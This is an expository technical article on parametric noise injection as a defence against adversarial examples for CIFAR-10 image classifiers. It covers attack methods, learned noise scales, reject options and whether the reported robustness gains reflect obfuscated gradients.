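# Parametric Noise Injection as a Defence Against Adversarial Examples, and Its Use with a Fixed Clean-Rejection Rate

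## Adversarial examples, random defences and the option to refuse

Parametric noise injection (PNI) is a method for making neural networks harder to fool with deliberately altered inputs. It adds Gaussian noise to a network's weights, its activations or the input image, and adjusts the amount of noise in each layer during training. Rakin, He and Fan (2018) introduced it for image classifiers in *Parametric Noise Injection*. The noise stays on after training, so the same picture can receive different labels on different runs. Disagreement between runs can serve as a warning sign, and a system can decline to answer when the runs disagree too much. The designers of a later defence, Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing, applied a rule of this kind to PNI, with the threshold set to reject 10% of the unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. They did not change the learned noise amounts.

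An image classification network passes an image's pixel values through a series of layers and outputs one score per class. The class with the highest score is the predicted label. The weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and the activations are the intermediate values that the layers compute for a particular image.

### Adversarial examples and the limit on the attacker

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model misclassify it, when the model classified the original correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every sample on every network they studied. Random changes did far less harm. One small network for handwritten digits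 misclassified all of its images after tailored changes with an average size of 0.058 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1), but made no errors under Gaussian noise of size 0.1.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that tailored changes affect a network more than random ones because their effects add up across the inputs. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of *n* input values, with weights of average size *m*. An attacker who moves every input by a small amount ε, in the direction of its weight's sign, shifts the sum by ε*mn*. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel, and with equal weights the typical shift is about ε*m*√*n*. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the tailored change shifts the sum about 55 times as much as the random one.

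CIFAR-10 is the standard test bed for most of the work on PNI: 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, 10,000 of them reserved for testing. The usual rule there is that no colour value of any pixel may change by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, or 8/255 when pixels run from 0 to 1. If δ is the change to the image, the perturbation limit is

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = 8/255.$$

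The rule is a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person". RobustBench, a public library of robust models, still uses this limit in its CIFAR-10 example. Some studies instead measure the change by its Euclidean length (the 2-norm), so their figures are not directly comparable with those based on this limit.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the architecture, the weights and a full description of the defence, and can compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel to increase the network's error. If the defence is random, the attacker knows the noise distribution but cannot predict the particular draw. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the example on another model, without needing the target's weights, and hopes that it also works on the target. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) describes such transfer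 between models with different architectures and training data, and Szegedy and colleagues had already seen it between networks trained on separate halves of a dataset. In a query attack, the attacker submits inputs to the target and reads the output scores. Rakin and colleagues used a query attack called zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), which estimates the gradient from those scores alone.

### FGSM, PGD and adversarial training

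Let *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) be the loss, a number that grows as a network with weights θ does worse on image *x* with true label *y*. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, takes one step of the full permitted size:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

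$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + a \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here *a* is the step size, and Π brings any value that has moved more than ε from the original image back within that limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD at a random point inside the limit and, for CIFAR-10, took 7 steps of size 2 with a limit of 8. Seven such steps could change a value by 14, so the projection is needed to enforce the limit. When they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around individual images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients will do much better than PGD.

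Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM images, and on handwritten digits the error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues stated the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

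Each training step approximates the inner maximum, which is the attacker's problem, by running PGD on a batch of images with the current weights. It then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, as a step towards the outer minimum. By Danskin's theorem, this update is a valid downhill direction for the outer problem if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for ordinary networks, so the evidence for the method is experimental. The adversarial loss fell steadily during training. The inner loop needs a strong attack, because when the perturbation limit was large, networks trained only on FGSM images overfitted to those images and had no resistance to PGD.

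Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Mądry and colleagues' results for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network show how much robust accuracy depends on the attack.

| Attack, with a limit of 8 | Attacker's access | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | White-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | White-box | 50.0% |
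| PGD, 20 steps | White-box | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, built on a separately trained copy | Transfer | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, built on a copy trained on clean images | Transfer | 86.0% |

The same architecture reaches 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so gaining robustness lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. The table also shows why any robust accuracy is an upper bound, since a better attack can only lower it. Researchers now usually also test with AutoAttack, a fixed collection of strong attacks that *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) calls the most widely trusted benchmark. The problem remains far from solved at 8/255. The robust CIFAR-10 models charted in *VanillaBench* (2026) score between 27% and 64% under AutoAttack, with clean accuracy between 82% and 94%, while *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the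 Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% for a mid-sized network using a form of adversarial training that needs less computation.

### Classifiers that depend on a random draw

A stochastic classifier's output depends on random noise as well as on its input. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) write such a classifier as *f*(*x*, *z*), where *x* is the input and *z* is a fresh sample from the noise distribution each time the network runs. The label is fixed for a given *x* and *z*, just as an ordinary network's label is fixed for a given *x*.

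"Accuracy" now has two meanings. Single-draw accuracy is the probability that one noisy run gives the right label, averaged over the test images. Majority-vote accuracy is the share of images for which the right label is the most frequent one over many runs. With enough draws, voting raises an image's contribution to 1 if the correct label is the most likely one and lowers it to 0 if a wrong label is. For example, an image that gets its correct label in 70% of draws contributes 0.7 to single-draw accuracy and 1 to majority-vote accuracy. If an attack pushes the correct label down to 30% of draws and lifts a wrong label to 60%, those contributions fall to 0.3 and 0.

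Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, observed both effects, although they averaged class probabilities over runs instead of counting votes. On CIFAR-10, averaging 50 runs beat a single run by about 8 percentage points when the attack was weak. Under very strong attacks the average did worse than a single run, and they guessed that this was for the reason given above, that most draws were wrong by then. Clean accuracy levelled off at about ten runs.

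### Why noise was expected to help

One argument for noise is that it regularises training, meaning that it discourages the network from fitting the training images too closely. A network that must give the right answer under many random disturbances should end up with outputs that change slowly around each image. Liu and colleagues made this more precise. For noise with a small variance σ², the average loss is approximately

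$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[L_z\big] \approx L_0 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H),$$

where *L*₀ is the loss without noise and Tr(*H*) adds up the curvature of the loss along each noisy value. Training with noise thus penalises sharp curvature. To get from there to a bound on how fast the loss can change, however, they had to assume that the loss is convex, which is not true of deep networks. The result is better read as a motivation than as a guarantee.

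Goodfellow and colleagues had already given a reason to doubt that training with random noise would protect a network. Noise with zero mean has, on average, no effect on a weighted sum, so most random disturbances are easy cases that teach the network little about the worst one. When they trained networks on digits with two kinds of random pixel noise, the noise made almost no difference. The error rates under FGSM were 86.2% and 90.4%, against 89.4% for the same kind of network without noise. PNI, by contrast, keeps the noise on at test time and combines it with adversarial training, which supplies the hard cases.

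The other argument is that randomness makes the attacker's gradient less reliable. FGSM and PGD use the network's gradient to decide which way to change each pixel. If the network is random, the attacker computes the gradient under one draw and the defender classifies the image under another. A step that raises the loss under the first draw may do little under the second, and the directions may partly cancel over the several steps of PGD. This does make standard attacks less successful, but a more careful search, such as one that averages the gradient over many draws, may still find adversarial examples. Popovic and colleagues describe the protection that noise gives in this way as usually only apparent. A stronger attack can help distinguish the two arguments, since a network should withstand it if noise has made the network smoother, but not if noise has only made its gradients noisy.

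### Noise set by hand

Two earlier defences added noise layers to networks, with noise levels set by hand rather than learned in training. The random self-ensemble of Liu and colleagues adds Gaussian noise before every convolution layer (the layers that scan an image for local patterns), during both training and testing. They tried four pairs of noise levels and chose a standard deviation of 0.2 before the first convolution and 0.1 before the others. More noise made the network more robust but less accurate under weak attacks. Training with the noise was essential. When they added it only at test time, accuracy dropped to about 20% even without an attack. Their main test used a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack adapted to the random layers. This attack balances the size of the change to the image against the chance of a wrong label. At one moderate setting on CIFAR-10, an undefended network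 kept 8.9% accuracy and the self-ensemble kept 86.1%.

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, derived the noise level from a formula. Differential privacy is a framework from database research: it adds enough randomness to a computation that a small change in the data can shift the distribution of outputs only by a bounded amount. Their defence, PixelDP, treats the pixels as the data. It has a single noise layer, placed early in the network, whose Gaussian noise has standard deviation

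$$\sigma = \sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta')}\;\frac{\Delta\, A}{\varepsilon'}.$$

*A* is the attack size the designer wants to withstand, Δ is the most that the layers before the noise can amplify a change in the input, and ε′ and δ′ set the strength of the privacy guarantee. Training uses one noise draw per image. At test time the network averages its scores over many draws. If the top score leads by a wide enough margin, the network certifies that, with high probability, no change up to a stated size can alter the label. A certificate typically needed about 300 draws, which took 42 times the computing time of a single run, while 25 draws were enough to pick the top label alone.

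PixelDP's guarantee holds, but only for small changes to the image. With noise set for changes of Euclidean length 0.1, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.5% to 87.0%. An attacker who changes every colour value by the full 8/255 makes a change of Euclidean length about 1.7. Under attacks that limit the change to each pixel separately, PixelDP was less accurate than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. At a limit of 0.06, PixelDP's accuracy fell to zero, while that network still had 22%.

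Rakin and colleagues accepted the basic idea of both defences but objected to setting the noise level by hand. Their usual test network has twenty layers with weights, and finding a good noise level for each by trial and error is impractical. PNI makes the noise level a parameter that gradient descent can adjust, with one parameter per layer by default.

### The option to refuse

All these classifiers can be made to label every input. A classifier with a reject option may instead return no label and pass the case on, for example to a person. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed, as one use of their certificates, acting only on predictions that pass the robustness check. When they required a certified size of at least 0.05 on CIFAR-10, a little over 60% of the test images passed, and the accepted predictions were 93.9% accurate. With a stricter requirement, fewer predictions passed and a larger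 share of them were correct.

Rejection creates two new ways to fail. The system may reject a good input (an unaltered image that it would have labelled correctly), or it may accept an attacked image and label it wrongly. Accepting an attacked image does no harm if the system still labels it correctly. It is easy to eliminate either error at the expense of the other, by rejecting everything or accepting everything. High accuracy on accepted inputs therefore means little unless we also know how many good inputs the system rejected to achieve it.

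A rejection rate also needs a stated denominator. The images that failed the PixelDP check, nearly 40% of all test images, include some that the network would have misclassified and was right to reject. The clean-rejection rate used with PNI counts only unattacked images that the network classifies correctly. A stochastic classifier can decide whether to reject an image using a simple score, the fraction of repeated draws that agree on the most frequent label. A threshold on that score fixes the clean-rejection rate. Two defences with the same rate can then be compared by how many attacked images they accept and mislabel.

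## How a layer's noise scale works and how it is learned

In PNI, a learned number called the noise scale, α, sets how much noise a layer gets. Take the weights of one layer and call them *v*₁ to *v*_N. Each time the network runs, PNI replaces every weight *v*ᵢ with

$$\tilde v_i = v_i + \alpha\,\eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(v_i-\mu)^2}.$$

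Here μ is the mean of the weights, so σ is their standard deviation, and each ηᵢ is a separate Gaussian draw. The noise scale α is therefore the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to that of the weights. With α = 0.1, the noise has one tenth of the weights' spread.

In the 2018 version of the PNI paper, Rakin and colleagues misprint the formula for σ, leaving out the square on the bracket. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so this formula would make σ zero for any set of weights and the layer would have no noise. Popovic and colleagues later copied the misprint. In the version for the 2019 Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition conference (CVPR), Rakin and colleagues drop the faulty line and state that the noise has the same variance as the values it is added to. Their released code also follows this rule, as the file that defines the noisy layers, *noise_layer.py*, calls a library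 function for the standard deviation of the weights. That function divides by *N* − 1 instead of *N*, but the difference is only about 0.1% even for the 432 weights in the smallest layer of their usual test network.

PNI ties the noise to σ so that training can't make it harmless by increasing a layer's weights. These networks rescale the output of each convolution to a standard spread, so without noise, multiplying all of a layer's weights by ten would leave the predictions unchanged. Noise of a fixed size would then be ten times smaller relative to the weights, whereas PNI's noise grows in proportion to them.

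### A worked example

If a unit has the weights (0.4, −0.2, 0.1, −0.3), their mean is zero and their squares add up to 0.30, so their standard deviation is σ = √(0.30/4) = 0.274. If α is 0.146, the value that one trained network reached in its first layer, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.146 × 0.274 = 0.040.

For the input (1, 0.5, 2, 1), the output without noise is 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.2. The noise on each weight reaches the output multiplied by the matching input value, and the variances of independent noises add. The standard deviation of the output is therefore

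$$0.040 \times \sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2 + 2^2 + 1^2} = 0.040 \times 2.5 = 0.1.$$

The output lies two standard deviations above zero, so its sign flips in about 2.3% of draws. If the sign decided the label, the label would change equally often.

If an attacker moves each input value by 0.1 in whichever direction lowers the output, the input becomes (0.9, 0.6, 1.9, 1.1) and the output without noise falls to 0.1. A noise-free unit would still give the original label every time. The noisy unit gives the other label in about 15% of draws, so repeated runs show that the input has moved closer to the boundary between the labels.

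### Where the noise can go

The same formula applies to any array of numbers in the network. PNI-W, which Rakin and colleagues use by default, adds noise to the weights of a convolution or fully connected layer. PNI-A adds noise to a layer's activations, either at its output (PNI-A-a) or at its input (PNI-A-b). PNI-I adds noise only to the input image. PNI-A-b already includes PNI-I, because the image is the first layer's input. Weight and activation noise can also be combined, as in PNI-W+A-a.

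A convolution layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so one draw of weight noise alters the filter in the same way everywhere. The released code draws weight noise once per pass through the network, so it processes every image in a batch with the same noisy weights. Activation noise, by contrast, is drawn separately for each value at each position.

In the worked example, doubling every input value doubles both the output and its standard deviation, so the flip rate stays at 2.3%. By contrast, noise added directly to a layer's output is scaled by the spread of all the activations in the array. A unit with a weak signal therefore gets as much noise as a unit with a strong one, and σ depends on the images being processed as well as on the weights.

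Rakin and colleagues found PNI-W the most effective version against their standard attacks, though they call the reason elusive. They guess that it works better because weight noise acts on each connection, while activation noise acts only on each unit. They compare this difference to the one between the older training methods DropConnect, which deletes random weights, and Dropout, which deletes random activations.

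The default is one α per layer, but the code also allows one per output channel (the output of one filter) or one per weight. In the 2018 version, Rakin and colleagues justify the default by the risk of too many parameters and the difficulty of getting α to converge. The same three researchers report results for all three options in the notes to their code, *CVPR 2019 PNI* (He, Rakin and Fan, 2019), using their usual network, ResNet-20, trained adversarially on CIFAR-10. The number of scales in the table follows from the network's architecture.

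| One α for each | Noise scales in ResNet-20 | Clean accuracy | PGD | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 20 | 84.89% | 45.94% | 54.48% |
| Output channel | 698 | 85.17% | 48.40% | 56.51% |
| Weight | 268,336 | 80.69% | 49.07% | 55.13% |

He and colleagues consider the channel version the best. Using a separate scale for every weight raises accuracy under PGD by another 0.7 points, but it lowers clean accuracy by 4.5 points and almost doubles the number of parameters to train. The attacks in this comparison did not average their gradients over several draws, so the ranking might change under an attack that does.

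### The gradient of the loss with respect to α

Gradient descent can adjust α only if the loss has a derivative with respect to it. PNI ensures this by drawing the random noise ηᵢ from a distribution that does not depend on α and then multiplying it by α. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2020) call this the reparameterisation trick in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*. It is a standard way to learn the variance of a noise source along with a network's other parameters.

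Once the program has drawn ηᵢ, it is an ordinary constant for the rest of that pass. The derivative of the noisy weight with respect to α is then simply ηᵢ, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde v_i}\,\frac{\partial \tilde v_i}{\partial \alpha} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde v_i}\,\eta_i.$$

The sum covers all the values that share the scale, which are those in a whole layer by default, or in a single channel if each channel has its own scale. Training already computes the first factor to update the weights, so learning α adds almost no computation. The code also treats σ as a constant, so the weight updates ignore how changing the weights changes the amount of noise.

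The derivative is positive if the draw pushed the weights in a direction that raises the loss, and the update then lowers α. It is negative if the draw reduced the loss, and the update then raises α. Suppose the correct answer for the unit in the worked example is "positive" and its loss is ln(1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* is the output. The draw η = (0.3, −0.1, −0.2, 0.4) raises the output from 0.2 to 0.2365, and the derivative with respect to α is −0.1103. Reversing every sign in the draw lowers the output to 0.1635 and gives a derivative of +0.1148. The two derivatives almost cancel, but their average is +0.0023, so α goes down over the pair. This happens because the loss curve bends upwards, so a step in the harmful direction raises the loss slightly more than an equal step in the helpful direction lowers it. One draw is therefore weak evidence of whether a layer has too much noise, and the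 trend only emerges over many updates.

The update itself uses momentum, as it does for the other parameters:

$$V_j = m\,V_{j-1} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha}, \qquad \alpha_j = \alpha_{j-1} - \rho\,V_j,$$

where *j* counts the updates, ρ is the learning rate and *m* sets how much of the previous change carries over. Every α starts at 0.25. At that level the unit in the worked example would flip in about 12% of draws.

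Nothing constrains α to be positive. Its sign doesn't affect the noise distribution, because a Gaussian draw is as likely to be η as −η. In Rakin and colleagues' plot of α during training, at least one layer's α appears to fall below zero.

Rakin and colleagues exempt α from weight decay, the common practice of pulling every parameter slightly towards zero at each update, because it would tend to remove the noise. They also train on clean and attacked images together, with equal weight:

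$$L_{\text{total}} = 0.5\,L(\text{clean image}) + 0.5\,L(\text{attacked image}).$$

Both terms use the noisy network. The clean term is there to keep accuracy on unaltered images from falling too far.

The attack used in training alters each image to move the network's prediction away from the label it gave the clean image, rather than away from the true label. This is a precaution against "label leaking", in which the altered pixels carry information about the correct label and the network learns to use it. He and colleagues note that, by default, adversarial training begins only after five epochs (passes through the training images), so until then only the ordinary loss acts on α.

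### Why ordinary training removes the noise

Without attacked images, α shrinks to almost nothing. The second-order expansion of the loss shows where the pull comes from. For one draw of the noise,

$$L(v+\alpha\eta) \approx L(v) + \alpha\sum_i \eta_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_{i,j}\eta_i\eta_j\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial v_i\,\partial v_j}.$$

Now average over draws. The middle term disappears because the noise has zero mean. In the last term, only the entries with *i* = *j* survive, because different weights receive independent noise. This leaves

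$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[L(v+\alpha\eta)\big] \approx L(v) + \frac{\alpha^2\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H),$$

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives and Tr(*H*) is the sum of its diagonal. This is the formula that Liu and colleagues used for noise set by hand, with α²σ² as the variance. *Noise Regularization for Conditional Density Estimation* (2019) contains the same derivation for noise added to data. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, give the version for weights but leave out the factor of one half, which does not affect the direction of the pull.

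For hand-set noise, the extra term is a reason for the weights to move to flatter regions of the loss. When α is learned, gradient descent has a much easier way to reduce the same term. Its derivative with respect to α is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[L(v+\alpha\eta)\big] \approx \alpha\,\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H),$$

so, leaving momentum aside, each update multiplies α by roughly 1 − ρσ²Tr(*H*). If the trace is positive and the learning rate small, α decays towards zero by a fraction of its current size at every step. Weight decay acts in just this way. Exempting α from weight decay thus removes one pull towards zero and leaves another of the same form in place, with a strength set by the curvature of the loss.

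The argument depends on the trace of *H* being positive. Dauphin and colleagues split *H* into two parts. The first reflects how the loss curves as the network's output scores change, and its trace is never negative for the usual classification losses. The second reflects how the scores themselves curve as the weights change. Its trace can have either sign, but this part is zero when the network fits its training data perfectly. Theorists often ignore the second part, as *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) does in the corresponding expansion for noise on activations.

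Dauphin and colleagues found that ignoring the second part can be misleading. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, penalising only the first part raised test accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, while weight noise, which penalises both, brought little improvement. The sign of the trace is therefore less certain early in training than late, when the network fits its training images closely. The expansion is also accurate only for small noise, and the starting value of 0.25 may be too large.

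A simpler argument needs no expansion. The training loss of a noisy network is an average over many noise-free networks, one for each possible draw. An average cannot be lower than its smallest value, so some fixed set of weights does at least as well without noise. Gradient descent may not find those weights, but in ordinary training, keeping α above zero does not lower the minimum achievable loss.

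Rakin and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting, in which the optimiser removes the noise to fit the training images more closely. *Learn2Perturb* (Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues, 2020), which proposed a later method with learned noise, gives the same explanation. It adds that training on PGD images only partly compensates, and that PNI's noise scales keep shrinking even then.

Rakin and colleagues still expected α to settle at a moderate value. They reasoned that too much noise would damage accuracy on both clean and attacked images, while too little would no longer regularise the network. The first reason is sound, because that damage directly increases the training loss. The second is harder to accept, because regularisation helps on images the network has not seen, whereas the gradient for α comes only from training images. Anything that keeps α from shrinking has to come from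 the half of the loss computed on attacked images.

### Three training runs on ResNet-20

Rakin and colleagues compared three ways of training the same network, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with one weight-noise scale per layer. The first was ordinary training on clean images. The second was adversarial training in which the noise was off while PGD generated the adversarial images but on during the weight updates. The third was adversarial training with the noise on during both steps. The table gives the final noise scales, with ranges for the later groups of layers.

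| Layer | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, no noise in the attack | Adversarial training, noise in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.146 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.049 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.097 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 5.856 | 0.771 |
| 6 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 7 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| 8–13 | 0.001–0.006 | 0.000–0.006 | 0.003–0.033 |
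| 14–19 | 0.003–0.009 | 0.000–0.002 | 0.001–0.008 |
| 20 (fully connected) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| **Clean accuracy** | 92.11% | 71.00% | 84.89% |
| **Accuracy under PGD** | 0.00% | 18.11% | 45.94% |
| **Accuracy under FGSM** | 14.08% | 26.34% | 54.48% |

Ordinary training left no α above 0.009, effectively removing the noise. The network's accuracies match, to rounding, those that Rakin and colleagues report for the same network with no defence: 92.1% on clean images, 0.0% under PGD and 14.1% under FGSM.

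In the second run, nineteen scales collapsed, but the one in the fifth layer grew to 5.856. Noise then accounts for about 97% of the variance of that layer's weights, so each pass uses something close to a random filter. The network still classified 71% of clean images correctly, probably because a ResNet has shortcut connections that carry information around pairs of layers. Under PGD, its accuracy was 18.11%, far below the 39.14% that Rakin and colleagues measured after adversarial training without noise. They say the large value had not converged and suspect exploding gradients, meaning updates that grow out of control.

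In the third run the noise remained, mostly in layers near the front of the network. The fifth layer's α ended at 0.771, where noise makes up about 37% of the variance of the weights, and the first layer's ended at 0.146. With α = 0.771, the unit in the worked example would flip in about 35% of draws. Accuracy under PGD was 6.8 points higher than with plain adversarial training, and clean accuracy was slightly higher. The network gains accuracy under PGD only if the noise is on at test time. With the noise off, it does worse than a network from plain adversarial training.

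Even here, nineteen of the twenty scales finished below their starting value of 0.25, and twelve finished below 0.01. This fits the complaint of Jeddi and colleagues that adversarial training slows the decline without stopping it. One layer of the trained network has far more noise than all the others, so "noise in every layer" is a poor description of it. The table has only one set of scales for each procedure, so it does not show whether another run would leave the noise in the same layers.

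In the paper's supplement, Rakin and colleagues report that the first layer's α followed almost the same path when they used activation noise as well as weight noise. The layer's weights were more tightly clustered with weight noise alone, and they take this as a sign that PNI-W regularises more effectively. Because the noise is proportional to σ, a narrower spread of weights also means less noise in absolute terms, even if α stays the same.

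### What a single-draw attack can reward

Rakin and colleagues describe the training of α as a min-max game. More noise strengthens the defence but lowers accuracy on clean images, and less noise leaves the network open to attack. For the game to work, they argue, the noise has to be present when the attack builds its images. With PNI, the PGD step becomes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + a\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(v+\alpha\eta^{t},\,x^{t},\,y)\big)\Big),$$

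where *y* is the label that the attack tries to move away from and ηᵗ is the noise at step *t*. The released code draws new noise on every pass, so a seven-step attack meets seven different noisy networks and the weight update that follows meets an eighth. At each step the attack relies on the gradient from a single draw. Such a gradient, Eustratiadis and colleagues point out, does not give a correct estimate of the true one.

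Noise can lower the loss on attacked images by making the network harder to fool, or by making the training attack worse at finding images that fool it. The loss does not distinguish between these effects, so a noise scale trained against single-draw attacks may reflect a weaker attack as well as a more robust network. This is an inference from the training procedure. Rakin and colleagues disagree, arguing that misleading gradients are not the main source of PNI's gains.

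The inference can be made more exact by comparing three attackers. Write *L*_η(δ) for the loss under noise draw η when the attacker changes the image by δ, and let δ_η′ be the change that PGD finds using other draws, η′. For any fixed network,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta,\eta'}\big[L_\eta(\delta_{\eta'})\big] \;\le\; \max_{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[L_\eta(\delta)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[\max_{\delta} L_\eta(\delta)\big].$$

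The attacker on the right sees the noise draw in advance. Noise brings no advantage in training against this attacker, because the loss is an average over noise-free networks, and the best of them does at least as well as the average. The attacker in the middle knows the distribution of the noise but not the draw, and finds the change that does the most harm on average. If noise lowers the loss against this attacker, the protection is real, because no attacker can predict the draw. Training uses the attack on the left. The gap between the left and the middle is due to this attack's imperfect search, and a better attack can close it.

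Training minimises the quantity on the left, and α can lower it through either gap. The size of each gap has to be measured. Popovic and colleagues found that PNI's advantage disappears when the attacker averages gradients over noise draws, and they conclude that such noise mainly makes adversarial examples harder to find. We would expect this result if most of the reduction came from the first gap, although it does not show how α reached its value.

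Training limits the effect because the update for α treats the attacked image as fixed, so it doesn't directly reward α for disrupting the search that produced the image. It rewards α only if the finished image does less harm under the new noise draw than under the draws used to build it. The weights adapt at the same time, though, and may reach values at which different draws produce very different gradients, which would also make the attack less effective.

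The run with no noise in the attack may be an extreme case of this. In that run, PGD always attacked the noise-free network, while the loss was computed on the noisy one. Any noise that made the noisy network differ enough from the noise-free one would make the attack fail, and one very large α is enough to do that. If so, the scale of 5.856 worked against the training attack but was useless against the test attack. Exploding gradients could also have produced this value, and Rakin and colleagues' results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

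Adversarial training without noise can fail in a similar way, as it did for the networks that overfitted to FGSM images. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) explains that the network adapts to the one-step attack used in training until that attack's estimate of the loss becomes unreliable. PNI's training attack is harder to evade because it takes several steps, but it also has a specific weakness that the network could learn to exploit. Averaging each gradient over *k* draws during training would reduce that weakness, but every attack step would need roughly *k* times as much computation.

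## What the first tests found, and later ways of learning the noise

Rakin and colleagues tested PNI mainly on CIFAR-10, using PGD with 7 steps and a limit of 8/255, and averaged the results over five trials. The results date from 2018 and 2019, and the highest accuracy under PGD in their tables for PNI is 49.1%. The much larger adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had already reached 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD. The best CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench leaderboard now keep more than 70% accuracy at the same limit under AutoAttack, a much harder test.

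### Accuracy with the noise on and off

Rakin and colleagues tested each trained network with the noise on and with it set to zero. Without the noise, the attacker faces an ordinary network and can compute exact gradients. The table gives their results for ResNet-20 with the noise in different places.

| Where the noise is | Clean, noise on | PGD, noise on | Clean, noise off | PGD, noise off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
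| Nowhere (plain adversarial training) | – | – | 83.84% | 39.14% |
| Weights (PNI-W) | 84.89% | 45.94% | 85.48% | 31.45% |
| Input image (PNI-I) | 85.10% | 43.25% | 84.82% | 34.87% |
| Layer outputs (PNI-A-a) | 85.22% | 43.83% | 85.20% | 33.93% |
| Layer inputs (PNI-A-b) | 84.66% | 43.63% | 83.97% | 33.53% |
| Weights and layer outputs | 85.12% | 43.57% | 84.88% | 33.23% |
| Weights and layer inputs | 84.33% | 43.80% | 84.42% | 33.30% |

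Apart from PNI-W, all the versions score within 0.6 points of each other under PGD with the noise on, so the placement of the noise matters little among them. Adding noise only to the image, with a single noise scale, gains 4.1 points, compared with 6.8 for PNI-W. Adding activation noise to weight noise lowers this accuracy by about two points. PNI-W has the highest accuracy under PGD with the noise on and the lowest with it off.

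With the noise switched off, PNI-W's accuracy under PGD falls to 31.45%, 7.7 points below plain adversarial training. This counts against Rakin and colleagues' explanation that the gain comes from regularisation, with noisy training producing weights that are harder to fool. If that were the main effect, the weights should still be at least as robust without the noise as those from plain adversarial training. The network never trained without noise, so switching it off could do some damage by itself, but this is unlikely to explain the whole drop because clean accuracy rises slightly.

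The gain therefore depends on noise at test time. That noise may give real protection because the attacker cannot predict it, or it may only mislead the attacker's search for adversarial examples. Switching it off removes both effects, so comparing results with and without noise cannot separate them. Popovic and colleagues favour the second explanation.

In the 2018 version of their paper, Rakin and colleagues predict that defences acting only at test time will eventually fail against new attacks, and present PNI as an improvement in training. By that standard, PNI should be judged on its results with the noise off.

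Rakin and colleagues give several reasons for rejecting the idea that PNI merely weakens the attack. One is that PNI passes a five-point checklist for misleading gradients. They also argue that a method that works by regularising should improve robust accuracy without lowering clean accuracy, as PNI-W did on ResNet-20. But a weakened attack could produce the same result. If noise makes the training attack less effective, the network trains on easier images, and we would expect higher clean accuracy and less robust weights. The noise-off figures show this pattern. The pattern could also arise if their plain adversarial training used only attacked images, because PNI used an equal mix of clean and attacked images. They do not state whether the plain training used the same mix.

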